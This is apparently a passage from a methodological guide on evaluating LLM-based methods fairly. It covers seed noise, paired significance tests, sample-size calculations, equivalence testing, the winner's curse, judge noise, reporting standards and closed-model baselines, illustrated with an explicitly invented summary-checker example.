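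Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores on the small sets differed visibly between computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. Two evaluation programs gave the same AIME score for one model, but 22.2% and 17.7% for another. With three seeds per program, that gap could be seed noise. Averaging over ten seeds gives a more precise score on these 30 questions, but doesn't show how a model would do on other questions.

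In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and it lowered one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two runs on the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

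Scores can also vary much more between runs of the same setup. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of one setup on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, scored from 57.9% to 76.8%. That is about as much variation as if each task were decided by tossing a weighted coin in every run. An LLM judge scores this benchmark and writes new scoring criteria each time, so the variation comes from both the agent and the judge.

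Some agents' scores vary far less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks from the OSWorld benchmark with five different seeds and got the same score every time on 48 of them. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add no noise between runs, so an agent with few borderline tasks has a stable score.

| Test | Items | Worth of one item | Standard deviation between runs |
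|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, ten related models | 30 | 3.3 points | 3.3 to 7.7 points |
| OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| LiveMCPBench, one setup | 95 | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |
| MATH-500, ten related models | 500 | 0.2 points | 0.1 to 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 12 setups | 500 | 0.2 points | 0.7 to 1.8 points |

Noise depends on more than the number of test items, so researchers have to measure it for their own methods. A few repeated runs are enough for a rough estimate.

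### Comparing two methods on the same items

Two methods that answer the same questions share some of their noise. If the 500 sentences happen to be easy, both scores rise and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the items on which the two methods disagree. The invented counts are:

| Compared with the checker | Both right | Checker alone right | Baseline alone right | Both wrong |
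|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 385 | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| Repaired nine-sample vote | 400 | 30 | 25 | 45 |

Let b be the number of items that only the new method gets right, c the number that only the baseline gets right, and n the number of all items. Then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Against the original prompt, the gain is 25/500, or 5.0 points. The standard error is √(65 − 1.25) / 500, or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of 5.0 ± 3.1 points. A reader with only the two overall scores, 86% and 81%, would have to treat them as independent and would get 5.0 ± 4.6. Papers should therefore publish the result on each item so that others can calculate the narrower interval.

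McNemar's test computes a p-value from the same two counts. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, so b and c would be close. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For large counts, (b − c) / √(b + c) roughly follows a standard normal distribution. Here it is 25/√65 = 3.1, which gives p ≈ 0.002. An exact calculation using coin-toss probabilities gives 0.003. The exact test is better for small counts, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, uses it when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

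The invented checker's original gain was significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05. When the colleague compares the same checker with the repaired vote on the same sentences, the counts are 30 and 25, the gain is 1.0 ± 2.9 points and p is about 0.5. The first calculation was correct, but it established only that the checker beats one prompt whose parser discarded correct answers. A significance test compares the two methods it is given, so it cannot correct for a weak baseline, and a larger test set would only have given a more precise estimate of the misleading gain.

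Lin (2026) ran into this problem in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, a study of question answering on long videos. A model cannot take in a whole video, so a selection method picks a few frames for it. On 200 questions, with one frame allowed, Lin's selector scored 10.0 points higher than a baseline that always showed the model the first frame (p = 0.009). On all 900 questions, the lead shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. Showing the middle frame scored 5.1 points higher than showing the first, and slightly higher than the selector.

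The interval of ± 2.9 points covers the choice of sentences and the randomness of individual answers, but not noise that shifts many verdicts together, such as noise from retraining the classifier or moving to other hardware. To include the variation from retraining, the colleague would have to train the classifier several times and compare the gains.

### How many items a gain needs

A study can miss a real gain because it is too small. Its power is the probability that its test detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed in a paired comparison, which for right-or-wrong answers comes to

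n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here d is the share of items on which the methods disagree, and δ is the gain to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power.

The checker and the vote disagree on 55 of 500 sentences, a rate of 0.11. Detecting a one-point gain at that rate takes 7.85 × 0.1099 / 0.0001, or about 8,600 sentences. The colleague's 500 sentences can reliably detect only gains of about 4.2 points or more. Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of sentences needed.

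The less two systems disagree, the fewer test items are needed to detect a given difference between them. An ablation that changes one small part of the checker might alter the correctness of only 2% of its verdicts, and then about 1,600 sentences would be enough to detect a one-point gain. Pairing similarly reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

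Common sample-size calculators also make it easy to choose too few items. In one of Kotawala's examples, a paired comparison needed 1,028 items, but three of five standard tools led to 515 when the user took the sample size for independent samples and applied a textbook correction for pairing. The result was too low because those tools report the size of one of the two samples, while the paired difference contains the noise of both.

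On the same leaderboard, 11 of the 40 comparisons were on benchmarks too small to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was too small for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten, and for six when Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject. One such pair was 0.46 points apart on about 10,000 questions, with p = 0.049 by the approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. Detecting a gap that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

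Lin showed that testing on too few questions can reverse the sign of a measured gain. With eight frames allowed, the frame selector was 1.2 points ahead of evenly spaced frames on the full set of 900 questions. When Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the stored answers, the sign of the gain reversed in 35.8% of them, and 95% of the estimates fell within a range 10.5 points wide. Many reversals are expected when the true gain is close to zero, as it may be here. But papers in this field report gains of 1 to 5 points, and the smallest gains Lin's comparisons could reliably detect with 200 questions were 8 to 10 points.

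### Showing that two methods are equally good

A p-value of 0.5 does not show that the checker and the vote are equally good. The interval runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points, so the data are compatible with the vote being almost two points better or the checker being almost four points better.

To claim equality, researchers must choose a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the true difference is smaller than m in either direction. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new method is worse by m or more and one to rule out that it is better by m or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

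The 90% interval for the checker's gain over the vote is 1.0 ± 2.4, or −1.4 to +3.4 points. This establishes that the two methods are equivalent within five points, but not within three. It therefore rules out a gain over the vote as large as the developers' original five points, but not a gain of two or three points. Establishing equivalence within one point would take about 9,400 sentences even if the methods were equal, so showing that a small gain is absent takes about as much data as showing that it is present.

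Lin reached a similar conclusion with 900 questions. None of the selection methods was significantly better than evenly spaced frames. The largest estimated gain was 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +5.0. All the methods were equivalent to the baseline at a margin of five points, but none was at a margin of three. Each video had three questions, but accounting for that widened the standard errors by at most 2%.

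The margin decides the result, so its size needs a reason. Lin chose five points, the top of the range of gains that papers in the field report. Someone deciding whether to pay for the checker should instead set the margin at the smallest difference that would change their decision.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse arises because the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores was usually lucky as well as good. Suppose the developers of the invented checker had tried 20 wordings of a prompt on 100 validation sentences, and every wording had a true accuracy of 81%. The standard error of each score would be about 4 points. If the wordings' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 88% on average, seven points above its true accuracy. The effect would be smaller in practice because the wordings would fail on many of the same sentences, and using more sentences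 would also reduce it.

Choosing a method's settings on test data inflates its score, and so does choosing among dozens of agent designs on a few questions. An untouched test set removes this bias, but it requires setting data aside, and the final score depends on how the items happened to be divided.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a correction called SIREN, which reuses the evaluation items without letting any of them both choose and grade in the same round:

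1. Search for good prompts on a separate set of items, then freeze a shortlist.
2. Divide the evaluation items at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on the first half, and give each prompt a weight that rises smoothly with its score.
4. Score the prompts on the other half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new divisions (ten in the experiments) and average the results.

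The last step computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the evaluation items many times, counting each item's effect on both the choice of prompt weights and the final score. The prompt weights are smooth because, if each round picked only the top prompt, a tiny change in the data could change the pick when prompts are nearly tied. In simulations with near-ties, 95% intervals based on picking the top prompt contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, while those based on smooth weights did so 93.7% to 96.0% of the time.

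A test of SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, 11 models and two methods of searching for prompts. The usual practice of reporting the best score on the shared evaluation items overstated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The usual practice was right about whether the tuned prompt beat the default one in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN was right in 167.

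This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighting rule. In these experiments, the rule gives a prompt that is ten points more accurate only about 1.1 times the weight, so the reference is close to the average quality of the shortlist. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and an average one. A simpler method in the same experiments picked the winner on one half of the data, scored it on the other half and averaged the results over ten splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best shared score, which is probably closer to the size of the winner's curse here.

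SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the shortlist. Its intervals describe how the result would vary with new evaluation items, but they don't account for how a second search might have changed the shortlist. A user who will deploy a single prompt can evaluate it more directly on an untouched test set.

### Noise from LLM judges

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or a summary, have no answer that a program can check, so researchers often use another LLM to rate the outputs. This judge adds noise because it may rate the same text differently from one run to the next, and because it may consistently give higher ratings to one method's style when another judge would not.

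Rating the same outputs again measures variation in the judge's ratings but not variation between runs of the method. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, three repeated judgings of the same runs gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for the two agents. Three complete reruns of the agents gave 1.21 and 0.70. The ranking did not change in either test, but neither test would reveal a judge's consistent bias toward one agent.

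Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the preferences as well. Nine LLM judges rated answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The questions came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and a set that Anand built. The smallest difference that such a test can resolve is

1.96 × √(2 × (A / items + J / judges + R))

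where A is the variance due to systems doing better on some items than on others, J is the variance due to judges favouring some systems, and R stands for remaining terms that also shrink as items are added. J is divided only by the number of judges. With one judge, a million items would leave it untouched, and the smallest resolvable difference would still be between 0.40 and 1.09 points.

Anand then collected 60 rating-scale improvements claimed in published papers and converted them to the same 0–5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, the smallest resolvable difference was 0.41 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.54 on MT-Bench, 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on Anand's own set. The median claimed gain is therefore too small for any of the four benchmarks to resolve.

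Most of the 60 claims came from tests that Anand had not measured, so the comparison for all 60 is rough. Seventeen were on MT-Bench itself, with a median gain of 0.17 points, and all 17 were below the 0.54-point threshold for MT-Bench. Using MT-Bench's own instructions for judges in place of Anand's general ones lowered the threshold by less than a tenth, far too little to change this result. However, the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and six current judges agreed with each other considerably more than the full panel did. A judge may also treat a method and a baseline built on the same LLM more alike than it treats two unrelated models. Both points suggest that the true threshold is lower for some of these papers. A gain below the threshold may still be real, but the published evaluation cannot establish it.

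Asking the judge which of two answers is better, rather than for a rating, removed most of the disagreement between judges. In a smaller experiment with 12 systems, one judge was then about as reliable as a panel. But the order of the answers now biased the results. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this type. Researchers can cancel most of this bias by running every comparison in both orders, but Anand found that only about 16% of papers reported controlling the order. Even with balanced orders, 37 of the 53 gains were too small to detect with one judge at the usual number of items.

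Repeated runs can also understate noise if they return stored replies. The service Anand used to reach the judges saved earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical copies, which made every judge look perfectly consistent. Anyone who measures noise by repeating runs needs to check that the replies are new.

Human raters do not solve the problem. On a set of summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers, both groups had stronger preferences for particular systems, relative to the real differences between systems, than the LLM judges did. But LLM judges can agree with one another and still rank systems differently from experts. When Anand went from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items, the judges' reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96 (1 would be perfect), while the rank correlation between their ordering of the systems and the experts' rose only from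 0.60 to 0.71.

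## Judging a published claim and planning a fair test

A reader with one paper and one hour can't rerun any experiments, but they can find out how much of the claim the evidence supports if they make the checks in a sensible order.

### One paper in one hour

ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, tells reviewers to read a paper at least twice and to skip the results on the first pass. This is because a result can seem obvious in hindsight, and people tend to dismiss results that contradict their beliefs. Any reader can take the same precaution by writing down what the abstract promises, and what evidence would be enough to support it, before looking at the results table.

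| Minutes | What to look for | What an omission means |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The full claim: method, baseline, task, data, resources and amount | The claim is too vague to test, so take the narrowest version that fits the results |
| 5–20 | A plain prompt to the same LLM, a simple baseline and the best existing method | Without the plain prompt, the LLM alone may produce the score. Without an existing method, "beats existing methods" has no support |
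| 20–30 | The baseline's prompt, parser and number of tuning trials | The lead may be too large |
| 30–40 | Tokens or money per item on each side | Extra computation may explain the gain |
| 40–50 | The items used to choose settings, and the reasons for choosing these datasets | The test score may really be a validation score, or the datasets may favour the method |
| 50–55 | The number of test items and an interval for the gain | Chance may explain the gain, but a rough estimate is possible |
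| 55–60 | Code, prompts and the output for every item | Outsiders can't check the result, which may still be right |

The baseline check comes early because no later check in the table can make up for a weak baseline. If a paper claims to beat existing methods but tested none, the reader knows after 20 minutes that the broad claim lacks support and can spend the remaining time on a narrower claim.

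A reader can estimate in a minute how large a gap chance could produce. If two methods score around 85% on the same n items and the paper gives only their overall scores, the gap between them is uncertain by about 100/√n points either way, which is 4.5 points for 500 items and 18 points for 30. The range is wider for scores nearer 50%. Results for each item would usually narrow it, so a gap inside the range is unresolved rather than refuted.

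Some settings that seem to be missing from a paper are in the appendix or the released code, where authors often put them. Searching both for "validation", "default", "seed", "temperature" and "tokens" finds most of them quickly. Other omissions don't matter. ACL Rolling Review reminds reviewers that they can always think of one more experiment, and that a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claim. Failing to beat the best existing system is not a weakness if the authors never claimed to beat it.

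### "Not shown" and "false"

Nearly every omission in the table leads to the verdict "not shown". This verdict means that the evidence fails to rule out some other explanation, though the paper's explanation may still be correct. In the 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning, low starting scores were a good reason to doubt the size of the reported gains. But it would have been wrong to conclude that such training does nothing, because models trained with correct rewards still improved when Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same setup throughout.

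Calling a claim false requires a result that contradicts it. A fair rerun contradicts the claim if a baseline with no more resources scores at least as well, with a large enough margin or enough items to make chance an unlikely explanation. So does an interval that excludes a gain as large as the reported one, or a reconstructed error whose correction removes the gain. Even then, only the comparison is false, and the method may still help under untested conditions, as mixed training might.

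The verdict "not shown" is enough for a buyer to turn a tool down. For a researcher, it identifies an experiment worth running.

### What each level of evidence supports

In the table below, each row assumes the evidence in all the rows above it.

| Evidence added | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| A higher score on one dataset | "Our method scored higher than this baseline in our setup on one dataset." |
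| An interval for the gain that excludes zero | "On items like these, our method scores higher than this baseline as we set it up." |
| The same LLM, equal tuning and a working parser for both sides | "It scores higher than a well-tuned plain prompt on items like these." |
| A baseline that used at least as many tokens or as much money | "It scores higher at equal cost on items like these." |
| The best published methods, run on the same terms | "It scores higher than the best published methods we know of, at equal cost, on items like these." |
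| Several dissimilar datasets chosen in advance, and a lead that passes the three checks across datasets | "It is better on average, and on most datasets, for this kind of data." |
| Each dataset unseen in turn | "It is also better on these datasets without training on them." |
| Many datasets, LLMs from several makers and generations, and a repeat by another team | "It is better in general at equal cost for this task." |

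A paper can skip a row if it limits its claim to what it tested. For example, if its only baseline is an untuned prompt, it can say that the method beat an untuned prompt on ten datasets. A claim about why a method is better also needs an ablation. For narrow leads, Oh recommends wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art", along with the share of datasets won and the effect size, since readers may take even "ranks first" to mean general superiority.

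The invented paper on the summary checker reaches the second row. Its gain over the original prompt was 5.0 ± 3.1 points, so its authors could write that the checker gets between 2 and 8 more sentences in a hundred right than their prompt, on sentences like those in the test. It fails at the third row, because the prompt was badly set up. After the colleague's tests, the invented authors could write:

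"Our checker was right on 430 of 500 sentences from one dataset, and a nine-sample vote using as many tokens was right on 425. Chance could easily produce this gap. When we retrained the classifier on each of four other datasets, the checker scored nine points higher than the vote on one and one point lower on each of the other three. In a separate test on a dataset outside its training data, the checker scored nine points lower than the vote."

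The evidence does not show that the checker "beats existing methods", because nobody ran another published checker. It also does not show a gain over the vote on the original dataset, and it contradicts a gain as large as five points.

### A test that could settle the matter

The invented results don't show whether, on datasets it was not trained on, the checker gives at least one more correct verdict per hundred than the same LLM without discussion when both use the same number of tokens. A team could test this as follows.

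1. Publish a dated protocol before running anything on the test data. It gives the claim, the primary metric, the smallest gain worth having (one point) and the conclusion that the team will draw from each possible result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, drew on 52 papers about evaluation practice for a list of what to settle at this stage, including scoring, splits, baselines and contamination checks.
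2. Use the original dataset only for development. The team chooses prompts, worked examples and settings there, with 20 tuning trials for each method.
3. Choose ten other datasets by written rules. They should differ in source and format, and some should have appeared after the LLM's training data ends.
4. Run the trivial baseline, the linear classifier on embeddings, a greedy pass with the repaired prompt, the nine-sample vote and the best published checker. Add a version of the vote in which a small classifier, trained on labelled sentences, reads the nine replies.
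5. Allow the checker and the vote 7,200 tokens per sentence each.
6. Train each classifier on nine datasets and test it on the tenth, in turn. The agents' discussions don't depend on the classifier, so the team can run them once, store them, and retrain the classifier with several seeds at almost no cost.
7. Draw 860 sentences from each dataset, 8,600 in all. Taking one sentence per summary avoids groups of related errors.
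8. Compute the average gain over the vote. If its 95% interval lies above zero, report a gain on these ten datasets. If its 90% interval lies within one point of zero on both sides, report that the two methods are equivalent. Otherwise, report that the test was inconclusive.

The classifier that reads nine independent replies is the baseline most likely to explain a gain. It uses the same labelled data and as many tokens as the checker, but involves no discussion between agents. If it matches the checker, the labels produced the gain and the agents' messages added nothing. It needs no further LLM calls because it reads the replies already generated for the vote.

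The earlier calculation, which assumed that the two methods disagree on 11% of sentences, showed that 8,600 sentences are enough to detect a one-point average gain on these ten datasets. On a single dataset, a test on 860 sentences can reliably detect only gains of about 3.2 points or more.

Adding more sentences cannot make ten datasets represent all others. In the invented five-dataset test, the gaps between the checker and the vote had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If gaps on new datasets vary as much, a test on ten datasets can reliably detect an average gain across datasets of this kind only if the gain is at least about 3.8 points. Detecting a one-point gain would take roughly 150 datasets. The plan can therefore determine whether the checker is better on these ten datasets, but it cannot establish a small gain in general unless the gaps turn out to be much more uniform.

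### What the test costs

For each sentence, the checker uses as many tokens as nine samples, the vote uses nine samples and the greedy pass uses one, at 800 tokens per sample:

8,600 sentences × 19 samples × 800 tokens ≈ 131 million tokens

About 76 million of these are prompt tokens and 55 million are reply tokens. Assuming $1 per million prompt tokens and $5 per million reply tokens, the total cost is about $350. A reasoning model that writes 4,000 thinking tokens before each reply would raise this to about $3,100. Prices differ between models and change often, and at a tenth of the assumed prices, the $350 total would fall to $35. The best published checker would add its own cost.

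Tuning takes more computation than this part of the test. Twenty trials each for the checker and the vote on 500 validation sentences use 144 million tokens, or about $380 at the assumed price. A paper that reported only its final runs would leave out more than half of the computation. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* asks authors to report the total computation for all experiments.

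Labels could cost more than either. If the datasets have no reliable labels and two people each spend a minute on every sentence, labelling takes about 290 hours. If that is too much, a team can raise the smallest gain the test is designed to detect. Detecting a three-point gain takes about 950 sentences, which reduces the cost of this part of the test to about $39 and the labelling time to 32 hours.

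### What to release

Other researchers can check a comparison only if they have the material behind it, for the baselines as well as the new method.

| Material | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| The items in each split | Look for overlap and reuse the same test |
| Full prompts, worked examples and parser code | Find faults in the evaluation setup |
| Every output for every item, with model version, date and token count | Compute paired intervals, apply another parser and compare budgets |
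| Trained classifiers and model checkpoints | Run the method and the baseline in one setup |
| A log of all tuning trials | See whether both sides had the same number |
| The dated protocol | See whether the analysis changed after the results came in |

If the team publishes its test items, later LLMs may train on them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises benchmark makers to keep some items private and to test for contamination. The team could publish nine of its ten datasets and keep the tenth private to test later models.

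Current reporting falls far short of this. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from public sources. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing. Some of these details may be in papers that the source databases don't cover. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

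### What conferences require

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a human baseline. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Papers that propose methods rather than benchmarks may do better or worse.

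Conferences now ask for much of what those papers lacked. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to look out for poorly tuned baselines, the best result from an unknown number of trials, missing significance tests and claims broader than the data support. It also uses a checklist to ask authors for the sizes of their data splits, the data they used to tune settings, and whether a score is a single run, an average or a maximum. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, but editors reject submissions without review if authors systematically leave questions unanswered.

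NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also requires a checklist. NeurIPS (2022) already included baselines among the main results that authors should make reproducible. For papers inspired by a practical use, NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* call for comparisons with both machine-learning baselines and common approaches outside machine learning.

Both organisations also set a cutoff after which a competing method is too new to be a required baseline. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), reviewers do not reject a submission for how it compares with work that appeared online after 1 March 2026, though authors should still compare with it where they can. ACL Rolling Review treats a missing reference as a problem only if the work was published at least three months before the deadline.

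The rules on code are looser. ICML (2026), another large machine-learning conference, considers whether code is available when making its decisions. NeurIPS (2026) requires code in its evaluations and datasets track when the main contribution is a reusable tool. Other papers in that track can explain why they have not released code, and reviewers judge whether they can assess the claims without it.

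Reviewers mostly check what authors disclose. ACL Rolling Review does not require them to run code or read appendices, and they have little time to do so. The service received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and says submissions are growing far faster than the number of reviewers (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). Acceptance at a conference therefore doesn't mean anyone has repeated the comparison.

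Some researchers do repeat comparisons, and conferences have begun to publish their results. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) made reproduction studies an official track, open to confirmations and partial replications as well as failed ones.

### Closed models as baselines

In April 2023 the language researcher Anna Rogers argued that closed models, which people can use only through the maker's service, cannot be studied properly. She proposed a rule, which Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, that a system that is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be a "requisite baseline". Under this rule, authors may include a closed model, but reviewers may not require one.

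Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that a provider can change a model without changing its name. The results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the measurement. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters or web searches, so outsiders can't tell whether a good score comes from the model or from these additions.

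Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that something is possible. It can support evaluations and comparisons only if the provider guarantees access to fixed versions, which they say no provider does. Downloadable models avoid this problem if researchers keep a copy and record their software and hardware.

Which model a study of an LLM-based method should use depends on the claim. If the claim is that a tool is better than what people can buy, the study has to test the product people can buy, and the result holds for that product on that date. If the claim is that discussion among agents helps, a downloadable model is a better choice. ACL Rolling Review similarly says that reviewers may ask for a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim.

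When the method and the baseline use the same closed model, its hidden parts affect both, though not necessarily equally. Alternating calls between the two ensures that a model update partway through the test also affects both. In the invented plan, the team could run the main test on a downloadable model and repeat it with about 950 sentences on a closed one.

### Results that go out of date

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argued in March 2026 that tables comparing LLMs are out of date by the time anyone reads them. Reiter also argues that a prompt that beats another with GPT-4o may not do so with GPT-5.4. Reiter thinks results stay useful longer when they show how close the best score is to solving the task, or which failures all the tested models share.

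Reiter's example is a preregistered trial in which members of the public used an LLM to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The success rate was 42–54% with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3 and 34–40% with Command R+. Reiter is less interested in that ranking than in the control group, which had no LLM but could, for example, search the web, and did better, at 55–67%. Reiter also notes that all three models did much better when they received the scenario directly than when a person described it to them. For Reiter, the most interesting lesson is that only high-quality experiments with people show how effective an LLM really is.

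Reiter's objection is convincing for rankings of LLMs, but less so for comparisons of a method with a baseline on the same LLM. The trial's most useful number is the control group's success rate, which is itself a baseline score and will still be informative when someone tests newer models.

A method's gain can also disappear as models improve. Loo found that voting adds almost nothing when a model is nearly always right. Researchers can test for this by running the comparison on an older and a newer LLM. If the gain is smaller on the newer one, it will probably shrink further with later models. If the code and data are public, others can repeat the comparison on each new model. Each repeat costs about $39 for 950 sentences at the assumed price.

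### Whether small groups can afford it

Authors can run Oh's checks across datasets on scores they already have, and wording the claim more modestly doesn't require new experiments either. Simple baselines take little work now that an LLM can write them. The cost of the rest of a fair test varies widely. A small group can probably afford a few hundred dollars of tokens for a method that only sends prompts, but many groups can't afford to retrain a large model with ten seeds or to pay experts for a human baseline.

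Outsiders can share some of the work. In July 2026, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use coding agents to check the conference's papers claim by claim. The first 750 participants who applied could each get $20 of computing credit, enough to check one small claim but not to run a test as large as the invented plan.

A group that can't afford a test can instead make a claim that doesn't require it. A comparison with one well-tuned baseline on one dataset is enough to support a true and useful claim from the upper part of the evidence table. Reviewing rules allow for such claims. ICLR, for example, asks reviewers whether a paper supports its claims and tells them that a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results.

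Modest claims may still put authors at a disadvantage. Oh argues that publication pressure rewards bold wording and that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, so a group that words its results carefully competes with others that don't. Oh therefore wants conferences to apply the same reporting rules to everyone, as medical journals did with CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. CONSORT required authors to say how they had run the experiments they reported, but not to run new ones.
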